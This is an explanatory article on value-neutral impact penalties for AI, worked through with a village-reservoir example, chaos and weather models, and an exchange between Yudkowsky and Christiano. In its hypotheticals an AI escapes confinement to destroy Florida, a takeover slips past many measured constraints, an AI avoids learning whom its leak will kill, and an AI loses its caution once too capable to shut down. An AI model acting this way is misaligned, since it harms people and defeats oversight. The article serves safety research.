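# Measuring an AI's impact by state distance and information: value-neutral definitions and how they work

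## What a value-neutral impact measure is

An impact measure is a rule that assigns a number to how much an artificial agent changes the world. Some AI safety researchers propose subtracting that number from the agent's score on its task, so that the agent favors ways of doing the task that change the world less. A measure is value-neutral if its definition doesn't specify which changes are good or bad, so breaking a vase and mending it both count as changes. The measures in this family compare the world with the agent acting to the world without it, and express the difference as a distance between states, a divergence between probability distributions, or a quantity of information.

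Impact measures respond to a worry that simple goals become dangerous when powerful systems pursue them. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) begins with three ordinary instructions: make paperclips, filter the spam in this account, and cure this person's cancer. A weak system will follow them roughly as intended because it has no other methods available. A powerful system has many more ways to comply, such as shutting down the internet to stop the spam or killing the patient to destroy the tumour. Designers can add clauses that forbid killing people, imprisoning them or reducing their liberty, but the list has to grow with the system's power, and one missing clause may be enough for disaster.

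Making the goal modest does not remove the problem. Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explained why in a Google talk that MIRI published as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. His example is the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia*, which scores 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Overfilling earns nothing extra, but the broom maximises its expected score, so even with a 99.9% chance of success it can try to gain the remaining tenth of a percentage point. It keeps fetching water because the cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim.

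"Change little" looks easier to define than "do no harm". *Low impact*, an Arbital article by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, suggests that "have fewer side effects" may have a simple core that a machine could learn from a manageable amount of training, whereas which features of the world matter is a complicated question about human values. A general penalty on change would also still apply if the system gained the ability to affect something nobody had thought to put on a list of forbidden effects. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) adds that people agree more about what is impactful than about what is good. For example, political enemies can dispute the merits of an invasion but agree that it is a large event.

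Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who has designed impact measures, told the podcast AXRP in 2021 that a measure probably cannot be both value-agnostic and useful. Naiff and Goel take a similar view, despite agreement about impact, because almost no physical change matters to any human.

The first explicit proposals came from Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in a LessWrong post, *The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed* (2012). Yudkowsky objected in the comments that such a penalty would push an AI towards more control over the world. Armstrong and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein worked the ideas into their 2015 paper, which went online in 2017 and is often cited with that date. Yudkowsky's Arbital article gathered the known failures in 2016. From 2018, much of the research turned to measures based on what the agent is able to achieve.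 Companies now include a plain-language version of the idea in the instructions for their products. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells its models to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones, and gives deleted files and sent emails as examples, but it attaches no computed penalty to them.

### The reservoir example

In an invented example, an AI must fill a village reservoir by tomorrow evening, either by running a pump (plan A) or by diverting the river (plan B). The table gives the AI's forecasts for each plan and for the case in which the AI is off.

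| | AI off | Plan A: pump | Plan B: divert the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the reservoir is full | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Probability that the river runs low | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Probability of rain tomorrow | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Electricity used | 0 kWh | 1,000 kWh | 1 kWh |

The example treats the variables as independent given the plan, so their probabilities multiply. Under plan A, the probability of a full reservoir, a low river and rain together is 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.027. With the AI off, it is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.0015. In reality, rain raises rivers, but assuming independence keeps the arithmetic short.

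Most people would choose the pump, but an AI whose objective covers only the reservoir chooses the diversion to gain nine percentage points.

### The penalised objective

Armstrong and Levinstein give the AI the objective

U = u − μR.

Here u is the score for the task, R is the impact penalty, and μ is a positive scaling factor that fixes how many points of task score one unit of impact costs. Let u be 1 if the reservoir is full and 0 otherwise, so that the expected value of u is the probability of a full reservoir. For R, take something crude for now: the absolute difference between the probability of a low river under the plan and the same probability with the AI off. That gives R = 0.05 for the pump and R = 0.85 for the diversion. The expected scores are then:

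- do nothing: 0.10
- plan A: 0.90 − 0.05μ
- plan B: 0.99 − 0.85μ

With μ = 0, the AI picks the diversion. With μ = 1, the scores are 0.10, 0.85 and 0.14, so it picks the pump. With μ = 20, both plans score below zero, so it does nothing. The AI picks the pump whenever μ is between about 0.11 and 16.

The score u must have an upper bound, and a system should be able to get close to that bound without extreme measures. If u instead gave one point for every thousand litres stored, without limit, a large enough scheme could gain more on the task than it lost to the penalty, unless R grew just as fast. With u capped at 1, the pump already scores 0.90, so no plan can beat it by more than 0.10 on the task. At μ = 1, every plan whose R exceeds the pump's by more than 0.10 therefore scores lower overall than the pump, including plans nobody has thought of. This protection weakens if modest plans do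 badly. If the pump succeeded only one time in five, extreme plans could gain up to 0.80 on the task.

Armstrong and Levinstein put no such ceiling on R, so the penalty keeps growing with impact. This carries its own risk. Arbital gives the example of a penalty that someone once wrote on a whiteboard as a fraction. Its denominator came close to zero in some imaginable worlds, so an agent with that penalty would have spent all its effort on reducing tiny probabilities of enormous penalties. To avoid this, the penalty for an outcome must not grow faster than the outcome's probability shrinks. A penalty made of differences between probabilities, like the crude one for the river, avoids the problem because it can never exceed 1. But then any catastrophe can subtract at most μ from the AI's utility, and a designer who sets μ too low has no other safeguard.

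How to set μ is an open problem. The natural procedure is to start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a designer might take a million steps through the "do nothing" range and then, with the next step, jump over the safe range into dangerous territory. Without the pump as an option in the reservoir example, the AI does nothing for every μ above about 1.05 and diverts the river for every μ below it, so no value of μ produces a good plan. Naiff and Goel add that the designer has to recognise the safe range on reaching it, and the AI may see some long-term effects that the designer can't.

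The range of safe μ values can also shrink because completing the task itself changes the world. If R adds the change in the probability of a full reservoir to the change in the river's probability, the pump's penalty rises from 0.05 to 0.85 and the diversion's from 0.85 to 1.74. The AI now picks the pump only for μ between about 0.10 and 0.94, whereas the upper limit was 16 before. In the worst case that Armstrong and Levinstein consider, people report and discuss the mere fact that the AI did anything, which then affects economic policy and the later development of AI, and there may be no safe value of μ.

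Recent experiments with trained agents show that penalties can reduce useful work as well as harm, though these penalties target specified bad behaviour rather than change as such. *RLVP* (2026) reports that agents trained with a penalty but no reward for the outcome avoided violations by achieving nothing, with zero success in every training run. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents do favours for one another, some of which damage the work of an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm among risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. Some of that safety came from helping less, as the share of favours granted fell from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success of the agents who had asked for help fell by the same amount. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the penalty's weight while the agent runs instead of fixing it in advance, and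 proves limits on how often violations occur, though someone must still define a violation.

### The world without the AI

The "AI off" column in the table needs a definition, because "the world without the AI" could mean several things. Armstrong and Levinstein define it by a physical event. The signal that starts the AI travels along a wire and passes through a noisy medium, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through and the AI starts, and not-X is the event that the signal is blocked and the AI stays off. The baseline is the probability distribution over worlds given not-X, and an AI has low impact if the distribution given X is not too different from it.

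The wire gives not-X a probability above zero. If that probability were zero, "the probability of a low river given not-X" would be undefined. The wire also makes the failure random. If the baseline were instead "the engineers decided against starting the AI", the comparison would include the effects of whatever changed their minds, such as a flood that had already filled the reservoir.

The designers can make the chance of failure as small as they like, which matters because they built the AI in order to use it. Suppose the gas blocks one signal in a million. The probability that the signal fails and the river also runs low is then 0.05 millionths. Dividing that by the one-in-a-million chance of failure gives 0.05, the figure in the table.

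Armstrong's 2012 post describes an earlier form of the device that uses two AIs. The "master" AI's only action is to write the source code of a "disciple" AI, and a random event either lets the code through (X = 1) or erases it (X = 0). Armstrong concedes that the AI must be able to locate X in its own model of the world, but considers this a much simpler problem than those that other approaches to counterfactuals face.

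In the later version, if the AI fails to start, people will probably try again, so the not-X world soon contains a running AI as well. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI's calculation could exclude these later attempts. They would also keep the AI in a sealed box that hides from people whether it is active, so that any visible difference between the two worlds comes from the AI's decisions and not from the news of its existence. They use ordinary conditional probability for simplicity, but note that a causal notion might work better for measuring what X causes rather than what it is evidence for.

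A measure can use a world where the agent was never switched on as its baseline and still depend on someone's values. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares an agent with the world in which nobody deploys it, but scores both worlds by the designer's preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below this baseline, and one that tidies the room could rise above it. A value-neutral R increases in both cases, whichever outcome the designer prefers.

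### Three choices

Every measure of this kind rests on three choices: a baseline, a description of the world, and a way to compare. In symbols,

R(plan) = D( P(V | X, plan), P(V | not-X) ),

where V is the list of variables that describe the world, P is the AI's forecast of their values, and D is a rule that turns two forecasts into one number. The crude river penalty takes the world given not-X as its baseline, has a single yes-or-no variable in V, and uses the absolute difference in probability as D.

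Changing any of the three can change the result. If V held only the electricity used, the pump would have a thousand times the impact of the diversion, and plan B would score better on both task and penalty for every μ. Adding rain to V would make no difference, since neither plan alters its probability. A longer and finer description picks up butterfly effects, because at the level of atoms every plan changes nearly everything. The baseline could instead be the state of the world when the AI started, or what would happen if it stopped acting now, and each alternative creates its own incentives.

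In a talk at Stanford in 2016, published as MIRI's *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky wrote down a measure that makes all three choices in one line:

R(a) = Σᵢ ‖xᵢᵃ − xᵢ^∅‖.

The baseline is a designated "do nothing" action ∅, the description is every element xᵢ of the AI's model of the world, and the comparison adds up how far each element moves when the AI takes action a instead. Naiff and Goel divide the subject slightly differently, into a baseline, an impact measure and a world model. Their impact measure covers both the description and the comparison, and their world model produces the forecasts P. Treating the world model separately is useful because the AI computes R from its own forecasts, so errors in them lead to errors in the penalty.

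The same three parts appear in current work on software agents. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats these agents' actions as risks for an insurer to price. Its baseline is a null action, its description is a set of external components such as ledgers, databases and permissions, and its comparison tests whether an action changes the probabilities of what those components do next. An action counts as a side effect only if it changes those probabilities and the agent cannot undo the change freely and immediately. A contract sets the list of components, and changes to anything outside the list are not priced.

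## Why every action changes everything, and why probabilities help

The most literal description of the world lists the position of every particle. If V is that list, the one-line measure from Yudkowsky's Stanford talk adds up how far each particle ends up from where it would have been if the AI had done nothing. Since the AI is unsure of these positions, R is the expected value of that total.

Arbital considers this measure after rejecting a simpler one, which only counts how many variables an action affects. A twitch of the thumb moves atoms, and their gravity tugs very slightly on everything it can reach, eventually including atoms on the far side of the galaxy, so the count is the same for every action. Adding up distances seems to solve this, since a tiny tug adds only a tiny amount. But the measure needs a careful definition of a particle. If R refers to atoms, and the AI later adopts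 a physics with only quarks, R drops to zero for every plan.

The sum ranks the reservoir plans sensibly for the first few hours, because diverting a whole river displaces more matter than pumping out some of its water. The ranking does not last, because the atmosphere is chaotic.

### How small differences grow

In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting states move apart at a rate proportional to the gap between them, so the gap grows exponentially while it is still small:

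δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt).

δ₀ is the initial gap and λ is the growth rate. The gap doubles every (ln 2)/λ days. For AI weather models, *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) estimates λ at about 0.3 to 0.5 per day, which means a doubling roughly every two days, in line with older estimates from physics-based forecasting. At 0.4 per day, a gap grows about 4,400-fold in three weeks.

The gap between the two versions of the weather stops growing once they are no more alike than two random days from the same season. Judt (2018), in *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations*, measured how long this takes by running a global model with 4 km grid cells twice, the second time with random noise of about 0.01 K added to the starting temperatures. Judt likens this noise to the effect of butterflies. The differences grew first through storm clouds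 and then, from the second day or so, through the large weather systems of the middle latitudes. Judt estimates that nothing about the original run's weather remains predictable after two to three weeks.

A sneeze disturbs the air far less than noise spread over the whole planet. Under the exponential law, a starting gap a thousand times smaller should take about 17 days longer to reach the same size. In real weather the delay is much shorter, because small-scale differences grow faster than large-scale ones. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) examined physics-based models in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. In these models, the smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, and shrinking the initial gap further added less and less delay. Judt's simulations also support the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's idea that weather can be predicted only a finite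 time ahead, however small the initial error.

### When the penalty reaches its ceiling

A few weeks after any action, then, nearly every molecule of air is somewhere else. The atmosphere contains so many more molecules than a village river that the river's own contribution vanishes in the total. Call that total R_max. The reservoir plans now score:

- plan A (pump): 0.90 − μR_max
- plan B (divert the river): 0.99 − μR_max

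The diversion scores better by 0.09 for any value of μ. A third plan that filled the reservoir by steering a hurricane over the village would also incur R_max. As Arbital describes the temptation, the AI is moving all those air molecules anyway, so it might as well have them end up somewhere useful.

Whether the AI acts depends on how the designers treat inaction. If doing nothing has R = 0, that option scores 0.10, so the AI does nothing when μR_max is above 0.89 and diverts the river when it is below. It never chooses the pump, whatever the value of μ. If inaction counts as an act, because the AI's transistors switch while it decides to do nothing, then every option has R = R_max and the AI behaves as if it had no penalty.

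Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) argue in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that when an environment is very sensitive to a trained agent's actions, a strong penalty stops the agent from acting and a weak one fails to distinguish harmful side effects from chaotic ones. They consider this tolerable if the environment is sensitive to unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, but not if it is sensitive to ordinary ones, such as moving about. Moving the baseline from the start of the task to the agent's previous step doesn't help, because a single step is enough to set off the divergence.

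Designers might not notice the problem during testing. Arbital warns that an AI may begin with a small causal model in which most of its actions leave most of the world unchanged, so it appears properly cautious in training. If it later learns that every action affects everything, every action gets the maximum penalty and the AI stops being cautious, possibly after it has become too intelligent to shut down.

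AI weather models show that the choice of model can matter a lot. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran four versions of Pangu-Weather, a neural network forecaster, with time steps of different lengths. With 24-hour steps, small differences grew slowly and the forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days. With one-hour steps, small differences grew rapidly, much as in physics-based models, but the forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Their explanation is that coarse training data leaves out the small, fast motions in which errors grow quickest. Anyone choosing a forecaster for its accuracy would pick the 24-hour version. In that version, a sneeze remains a small disturbance for longer than in physics-based models. An AI using it would therefore calculate penalties well below the ceiling, and could lose this apparent restraint after an upgrade to a finer model.

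Meteorologists face the same difficulty when they compare two simulations to find the effect of one change, such as wetter soil from irrigation. Ancell, Bogusz and colleagues (2018), in *The Issue of Chaos Seeding within Experiments*, found that any such change in a widely used weather model creates tiny numerical errors that spread faster than any real physical signal could. Where there are rain clouds, chaos amplifies these errors until they look like a distant effect of the irrigation. The researchers warn that this can lead to severe misreadings of what the change did.

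### Comparing forecasts instead of worlds

The remedy is to compare the AI's forecasts of the two worlds instead of the worlds themselves. The reservoir table gives a 0.30 probability of rain tomorrow, both with the AI off and under either plan. Suppose chaos has already made the rain in the two worlds independent, although in reality this would take weeks. Then it rains only in the AI's world with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and only in the other world with the same probability. The weather in the two worlds therefore differs with probability 0.42, even though the forecasts are identical.

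Writing V = 1 for rain, V = 0 for a dry day and E for the expected value, the two measures are:

- comparing worlds: E|V_on − V_off| = 0.42
- comparing forecasts: |E[V_on] − E[V_off]| = |0.30 − 0.30| = 0

The first calculation subtracts before averaging, and the second does the same steps in the opposite order. The 0.42 is a simple case of the ceiling from the previous section. Judt takes the differences between two simulations to have levelled off when they reach twice the natural variance of the weather. A yes-or-no variable with probability 0.3 has a variance of 0.21, and twice that is 0.42.

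Now suppose that the AI seeds clouds and raises the probability of rain to 0.90. The worlds differ with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, which isn't much more than the 0.42 when the AI does nothing in particular to the weather. But the gap between the forecasts rises from 0 to 0.60. Comparing forecasts therefore distinguishes deliberate rainmaking from the accidental changes in the weather that every action causes.

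Armstrong's 2012 post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, already has the AI estimate the probability of an outcome if it runs and the probability if it doesn't, and only then take the difference. Armstrong explains that estimating the difference directly fails in a chaotic world. If the AI suspects that running will cause a hurricane to end up somewhere different, it knows that the difference is large, even if it has no idea where the hurricane will be.

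### The 2012 exchange

Yudkowsky disagreed in the comments, arguing that physics is too unstable for any sealed box to contain an AI's effects, since even a different pattern of firing transistors causes larger and larger changes outside it. A penalty measured from a privileged null action would therefore make the AI take that action every time. It would also leave the AI free to pursue its other goals through anything the designers had counted as part of doing nothing, such as the radiation from its circuits or the timing of its display.

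Paul Christiano, who had helped Armstrong with the post, replied that the penalty depends on the AI's beliefs. For any statement about the future, the probability the AI assigns after one shuffle of electrons will generally be close to the probability it assigns after another. If a chaotic system has many random inputs, changing one hardly alters the distribution of outcomes. Similarly, what someone does today may change how a coin lands tomorrow without changing its chance of landing heads.

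Yudkowsky answered with a story in which somebody asks an AI that only answers questions whether a certain computer program ever halts. The answer "YES" makes the person sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI detects this, escapes its confinement and destroys Florida itself, imitating a hurricane as closely as it can, to return the world to its baseline.

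Christiano's response was that the AI would have nothing to put back, because the sneeze had not changed the probability of a hurricane. He suggested thinking of the hurricane as the XOR of a million events. An XOR is true when an odd number of its inputs are true, so changing any single input always reverses the result. Suppose that a hurricane is the XOR of the sneeze and n other independent events, and that the AI gives each of those events probability p. Then

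P(hurricane | sneeze) − P(hurricane | no sneeze) = (1 − 2p)ⁿ.

In each of the following cases, the sneeze decides whether the hurricane happens, but the other events determine how much it changes the probability. With one other event at p = 0.01, the probability of a hurricane is 0.99 after a sneeze and 0.01 without one, a gap of 0.98. Each further event at p = 0.01 has a 0.01 chance of reversing the result, which multiplies the gap by 0.98 again. A hundred events reduce the gap to 0.13, and a thousand reduce it to 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion. If even one event is a fair coin toss, the gap is exactly zero.

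Real hurricanes do not follow an XOR, which would give them a probability close to one half, but Christiano says the argument needs only an outcome that is sensitive enough to many inputs. A commenter, wedrifid, objected that the background probability exists only in the forecaster's ignorance, since in the actual universe the other events have definite values and the sneeze either causes a hurricane or doesn't. Christiano replied that some of the uncertainty comes from quantum events and would remain even for a forecaster who knew everything else. He added that a forecaster with limited computing power is in much the same position even in a deterministic universe. He cited Yao's XOR lemma, which is roughly the theorem that if single bits are somewhat hard to predict, the XOR of many of them is almost impossible to predict.

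A weather experiment supports Christiano's remark that shifting the odds of a hurricane takes "a very special influence". In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started from the weather of 22 September 2022, when Hurricane Fiona was heading north towards Canada. They searched for a small change to those starting conditions that would bring a deep storm, like Hurricane Sandy in 2012, to the east coast of the United States two days later, and found one after a thousand rounds of adjustment. The simulated storm turned sharply west and its central pressure fell to 919 hPa, well below Sandy's 940 (lower pressure means a stronger storm). None of 1,000 random temperature changes of matched size produced a storm close to it in position or strength. Their model was too coarse to resolve the core of a hurricane, but the contrast fits the XOR argument. A random nudge barely changes the forecast,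 while an AI that had run such a search and applied the result would expect the storm, so its penalty would rise.

### Remote effects that the AI can predict

Wedrifid then offered a different example, which Yudkowsky endorsed as close to the one he would have given. An AI receives another question about whether a program halts. The program is built so that the answer amounts to a proof of a theorem. The theorem leads to a new understanding of some applied physics, which leads to a new energy technology that changes society. Refusing to answer may be just as consequential, because the researchers would learn from the refusal that the question matters.

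The answer's effects don't cancel out. Suppose that each of the three steps from the answer to the technology follows with probability 0.9, and that the technology is impossible without the theorem. The answer then raises the probability of the technology from 0 to 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. The sneeze's effect had to pass through a thousand uncertain events, any of which could reverse it, whereas these three steps are fairly reliable and all make the technology more likely. The measured impact is correctly large, but the measure doesn't provide a way for the AI to be useful without having that impact.

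Christiano replied with a much narrower proposal. The penalty would cover only the world outside the box, and only for the next hour. During that hour, people would destroy everything in the box except one register holding the answer, which they would read after the hour was up. Yudkowsky asked whether this did more than give the AI a one-hour horizon, limit its output to a fixed number of bits and blow up the computer. Christiano called it a formal version of "stay in the box" and said he had argued only to show that butterfly effects were not the obstacle. He doubted that anyone could define reduced impact in a way that still let an AI perform tasks in the world. Yudkowsky ended up doubting the larger project too, but Christiano's point about chaos doesn't depend on it.

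### Foreseeable impact and actual impact

Armstrong and Levinstein define impact in terms of which changes can be predicted in advance. In their example, an AI makes breakfast on the day of a very close election. A capricious voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice partly as a result, and Alice wins. They do not count this as high impact, because many minor events could have swung such a close vote.

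That verdict depends on what the AI knows. If it understands the voter well enough to foresee the effect of apricots, the probability that Alice wins moves from about a half to nearly one, and the same breakfast counts as a large intervention. The same is true in the XOR calculation. For an AI that is 99% sure about each of the thousand other events, the sneeze shifts the hurricane's probability by 2 in a billion. If the AI knows enough to give each event only a one-in-a-million chance of being true, the shift is 0.998.

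Armstrong and Levinstein regard the AI's limited foresight as helpful because it keeps small accidental effects from registering, while large deliberate ones still do. Lindner and colleagues point out that the better an agent predicts the details, the more of its ordinary actions look impactful and the stronger its incentive to do nothing. But weakening its predictions would be a poor solution, because an agent needs them to avoid side effects.

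How far ahead we can predict also changes. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, adjusted the starting conditions given to an AI weather model and cut its average error at ten days by 86%, with some skill remaining out to 33 days. They could do this only by working backwards from weather that had already happened, and it is an open question whether anyone can find such starting conditions in real time. If an AI could, its impact penalty would start to include effects that today's forecasters treat as noise.

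Limited foresight can also hide harm. Arbital raises the possibility that an AI that minimises only foreseeable impacts may release poison into the environment as long as it doesn't know who will be hurt. Suppose the reservoir pump leaks a solvent that will kill exactly one of the village's 1,000 residents, each equally likely to be the victim. If V lists the residents one by one and R is the largest change in any single probability, then R = 0.001, whereas killing a resident identified in advance would give R = 1.

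Adding the total number of deaths to V partly fixes this. In a village where nobody else would die, the probability of at least one death goes from 0 to 1, so R is 1 again. But if deaths vary randomly from year to year around an average of ten (following a Poisson distribution, the usual model for such counts), the extra death raises the probability of more than ten deaths only from 0.42 to 0.54. No other threshold gives a bigger change. R is therefore only about 0.13, even though the extra death is certain, because the ordinary variation in deaths obscures it.

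In the same example, the penalty gives the AI a reason to avoid learning who the victim will be. If it ran a test to identify the victim beforehand and then recalculated R from its updated beliefs, the penalty on the list of residents would rise from 0.001 to 1. People, however, would consider it negligent not to check when you might be poisoning a village.

### Averaging over outside disturbances

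Lindner and colleagues recommend that research on trained agents move to probabilities. The penalties in use in 2021 compared the agent's state with a specific baseline trajectory, which in a chaotic environment will end up far from the agent's own. They point out that chaotic environments are just as sensitive to disturbances unrelated to the agent. They propose averaging over all those disturbances, which gives one distribution, p(s_t | A), for the state at time t if the agent takes the actions A, and another, p(s_t | B), if it follows the baseline actions B. The penalty is then a divergence between the two distributions. They knew of no method that had done this.

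One way to do this would be to simulate the world many times under both the agent's plan and the baseline, with fresh random disturbances in each run, and compare how often each outcome occurs. Sampling brings back some noise. If the true probability of rain is 0.30 in both cases, then with 100 runs of each, the two observed frequencies will typically differ by about 0.05, which is as large as the pump's real effect on the river in the crude measure. If R is the largest gap over a thousand independent variables like this one, sampling error alone will produce an R of about 0.2. Ten thousand runs of each would reduce that to about 0.02.

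This takes a great deal of computing for a detailed model of the atmosphere. Judt had enough for only three perturbed simulations to compare with the original. AI weather models need orders of magnitude less computing, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that small disturbances grew too slowly in the models with the most accurate forecasts, so the distributions those models produced could be too narrow.

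## Measuring change across millions of coarse variables

Comparing forecasts requires a list of things to forecast. Armstrong proposed a very long one in *The mathematics of reduced impact*, under the heading "Twenty (million) questions". It includes the GDP of every country, the volume of sewage pumped through every city, ticket prices for travelling circuses, the pesticides used on strawberries and the number of captioned cat pictures viewed each minute. Armstrong and Levinstein raised the number to twenty billion. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange.

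Most of these variables matter little by themselves. The hope is that an AI cannot gain great power without disturbing some of them, so the designers don't have to foresee how it would try.

### From variables to cells

The designers first choose the variables and divide the range of each continuous one into bins, for instance air pressure in steps of one hectopascal. The world vector V_w then lists the bin into which each variable falls in world w. Two worlds with the same vector belong to the same cell, however much they differ in other ways. The AI forecasts the probability of each cell given X (it is switched on) and given not-X (it is not), and the penalty is the largest gap between the two:

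R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | not-X)|.

The penalty needs cells because an exact description of a world includes whether the AI is running in it. Every exact world that is possible given X is therefore impossible given not-X, and the reverse. Armstrong's 2012 version of the penalty adds up the gaps instead of taking the largest, so on exact worlds it would be 1 + 1 = 2 for every plan, harmless or not. Once worlds are grouped, a world with a running AI can share a cell with a world without one, and the AI can check whether that cell is about equally likely given X and given not-X.

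Grouping does not remove chaos. Lindner and colleagues point out that chaotic effects can also show up in coarse features, such as the weather on a particular day. The air pressure in Dhaka is one such feature, so the scheme still relies on comparing forecasts to deal with the weather.

### The reservoir in four cells

Let the only two variables be whether the river runs low and whether it rains tomorrow. Multiplying the probabilities from the reservoir table gives four cells:

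| Cell | AI off | Plan A: pump | Gap for A | Plan B: divert the river | Gap for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River low, rain | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.270 | 0.255 |
| River low, dry | 0.035 | 0.070 | 0.035 | 0.630 | 0.595 |
| River normal, rain | 0.285 | 0.270 | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.255 |
| River normal, dry | 0.665 | 0.630 | 0.035 | 0.070 | 0.595 |

The largest gap is 0.035 for the pump and 0.595 for the diversion. The penalised scores are 0.90 − 0.035μ for the pump, 0.99 − 0.595μ for the diversion and 0.10 for doing nothing, so the AI picks the pump for any μ between about 0.16 and 23.

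Suppose the variables also include the AI's own electricity use, which is zero only when the AI is off. No cell is then possible both with the AI on and with it off, so each gap equals the cell's probability under the condition that allows it. The largest gap is 0.665 for both plans, from the cell with a normal river, no rain and no electricity used. The penalty is now the same for both plans, so an AI that acts at all will divert the river.

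For this reason, Armstrong and Levinstein exclude variables that are tied too directly to X, such as the AI's electricity consumption. They would allow the whole county's consumption if the AI's share is likely to be too small to distinguish from normal variation. Suppose the county uses 10 million kWh a day, with a standard deviation of 500,000. The pump's 1,000 kWh then raises the probability of above-average consumption by only about 0.0008.

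### Why the variables need no exact definition

Many approaches to AI safety require the designers to define terms such as "person" or "harm" correctly. Armstrong and Levinstein think their scheme avoids this requirement, because the variables only sort worlds into cells. They would define the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange as the signal on a particular wire. In a world with no stock exchange, the wire might carry noise or nothing, but that would be true whether the AI was on or off, and such worlds would still share cells. Nobody has to measure the variables precisely either, since the AI works from its own estimates.

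For example, a rain gauge might give the wrong answer one time in ten. If the chance of rain is 0.3, the gauge reports rain with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. An AI that doesn't affect the weather leaves this probability unchanged, so the error creates no false impact. If the AI seeds clouds and raises the chance of rain to 0.9, the gauge reports rain with probability 0.82. The measured change is 0.48, which is smaller than the true change of 0.6 but still clear.

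### Adding variables can shrink the penalty

With the river as the only variable, R was 0.05 for the pump and 0.85 for the diversion. Adding rain, which neither plan affects, cut both figures by 30%. This is because rain split each river cell into a dry part and a rainy part, and the larger part has only 70% of the gap. An unaffected variable with two equally likely values would halve both figures.

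A hundred independent variables of that kind are enough to make R negligible. No cell can then have a probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, so R cannot exceed that figure for any plan that does not affect those variables, even one that ends civilisation. *$\ell_p$ Testing and Learning of Discrete Distributions* (Waggoner, 2014) shows more generally that if no outcome has a probability above ε in either of two distributions, the probabilities they give any outcome differ by at most 2ε, even when the distributions have no outcome in common.

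Taken literally, the formula therefore gets weaker as the list grows. This is the opposite of what its designers wanted, though they say that "softer" versions of the maximum might also work. The 2012 sum over all cells does not have this defect. It is 0.10 for the pump and 1.70 for the diversion whether or not the list includes rain, and splitting a cell can never lower it.

Another fix is to measure the gap in each variable separately and take the largest. This fits Armstrong and Levinstein's picture of the variables as the sides of a box in a high-dimensional space, inside which the AI has to manoeuvre. Adding a variable can only tighten the box. But this rule misses changes in how variables combine. Suppose two towns each have a blackout with probability 0.5 on any night, independently, and the AI arranges for exactly one of them to have a blackout every night. Each town's probability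 is still 0.5, so the measured impact is zero. Comparing the cells does reveal the change, because the probability that both towns have a blackout falls from 0.25 to 0.

Naiff and Goel restate the scheme with numerical features instead of bins. One penalty they suggest is the expected size of the largest deviation in any feature. This subtracts before averaging, so chaotic differences between the two worlds raise the penalty again. If ten independent yes-or-no features behave like the rain in the earlier comparison, each differs between the two worlds with probability 0.42, and the chance that at least one differs is 1 − 0.58¹⁰, or 0.996. The penalty is therefore close to its maximum before the AI has done anything significant.

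### The argument from many constraints

Armstrong and Levinstein expect each added variable to make a hidden takeover harder, because the AI must satisfy all the constraints at once. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, and 266 yes-or-no variables give more cells than there are atoms in the observable universe. *The mathematics of reduced impact* expresses the same hope that, with enough varied measurements and a bounded task score, the AI will calculate that a takeover is unlikely to be worth the risk.

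*Chaining the evil genie*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related argument that taking over the world involves many steps that making paperclips does not, such as disabling the military, and that designers can penalise those steps without hindering a law-abiding paperclip maker. This penalty is easier to target than one based on a list of circus prices, but it is no longer value-neutral because somebody has to choose the steps.

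A simple model illustrates the argument's assumptions. Suppose a takeover has a one-in-a-thousand chance of noticeably disturbing any given variable, independently of the others. The chance that it noticeably disturbs none of n variables is then 0.999ⁿ, which is 37% for a thousand variables, 0.005% for ten thousand and less than 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ for a million.

Real variables are not independent. For readings taken along a grid, *M-CaStLe* (2026), a paper on finding causes in data spread over space and time, gives a standard correction:

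N_eff = N / (1 + 2 Σ ρ_k),

where N is the number of readings and ρ_k is the average correlation between readings k steps apart. Take a million sensors in a row, with a correlation of 0.99 between neighbours that shrinks by the same factor at each further step. The sum is 99, the divisor is 199, and the million readings are worth about 5,000 independent ones. The chance of an undisturbed list rises from practically nothing to 0.7%. The correction is meant for estimating averages, so it is only a rough guide to how many constraints the AI really faces.

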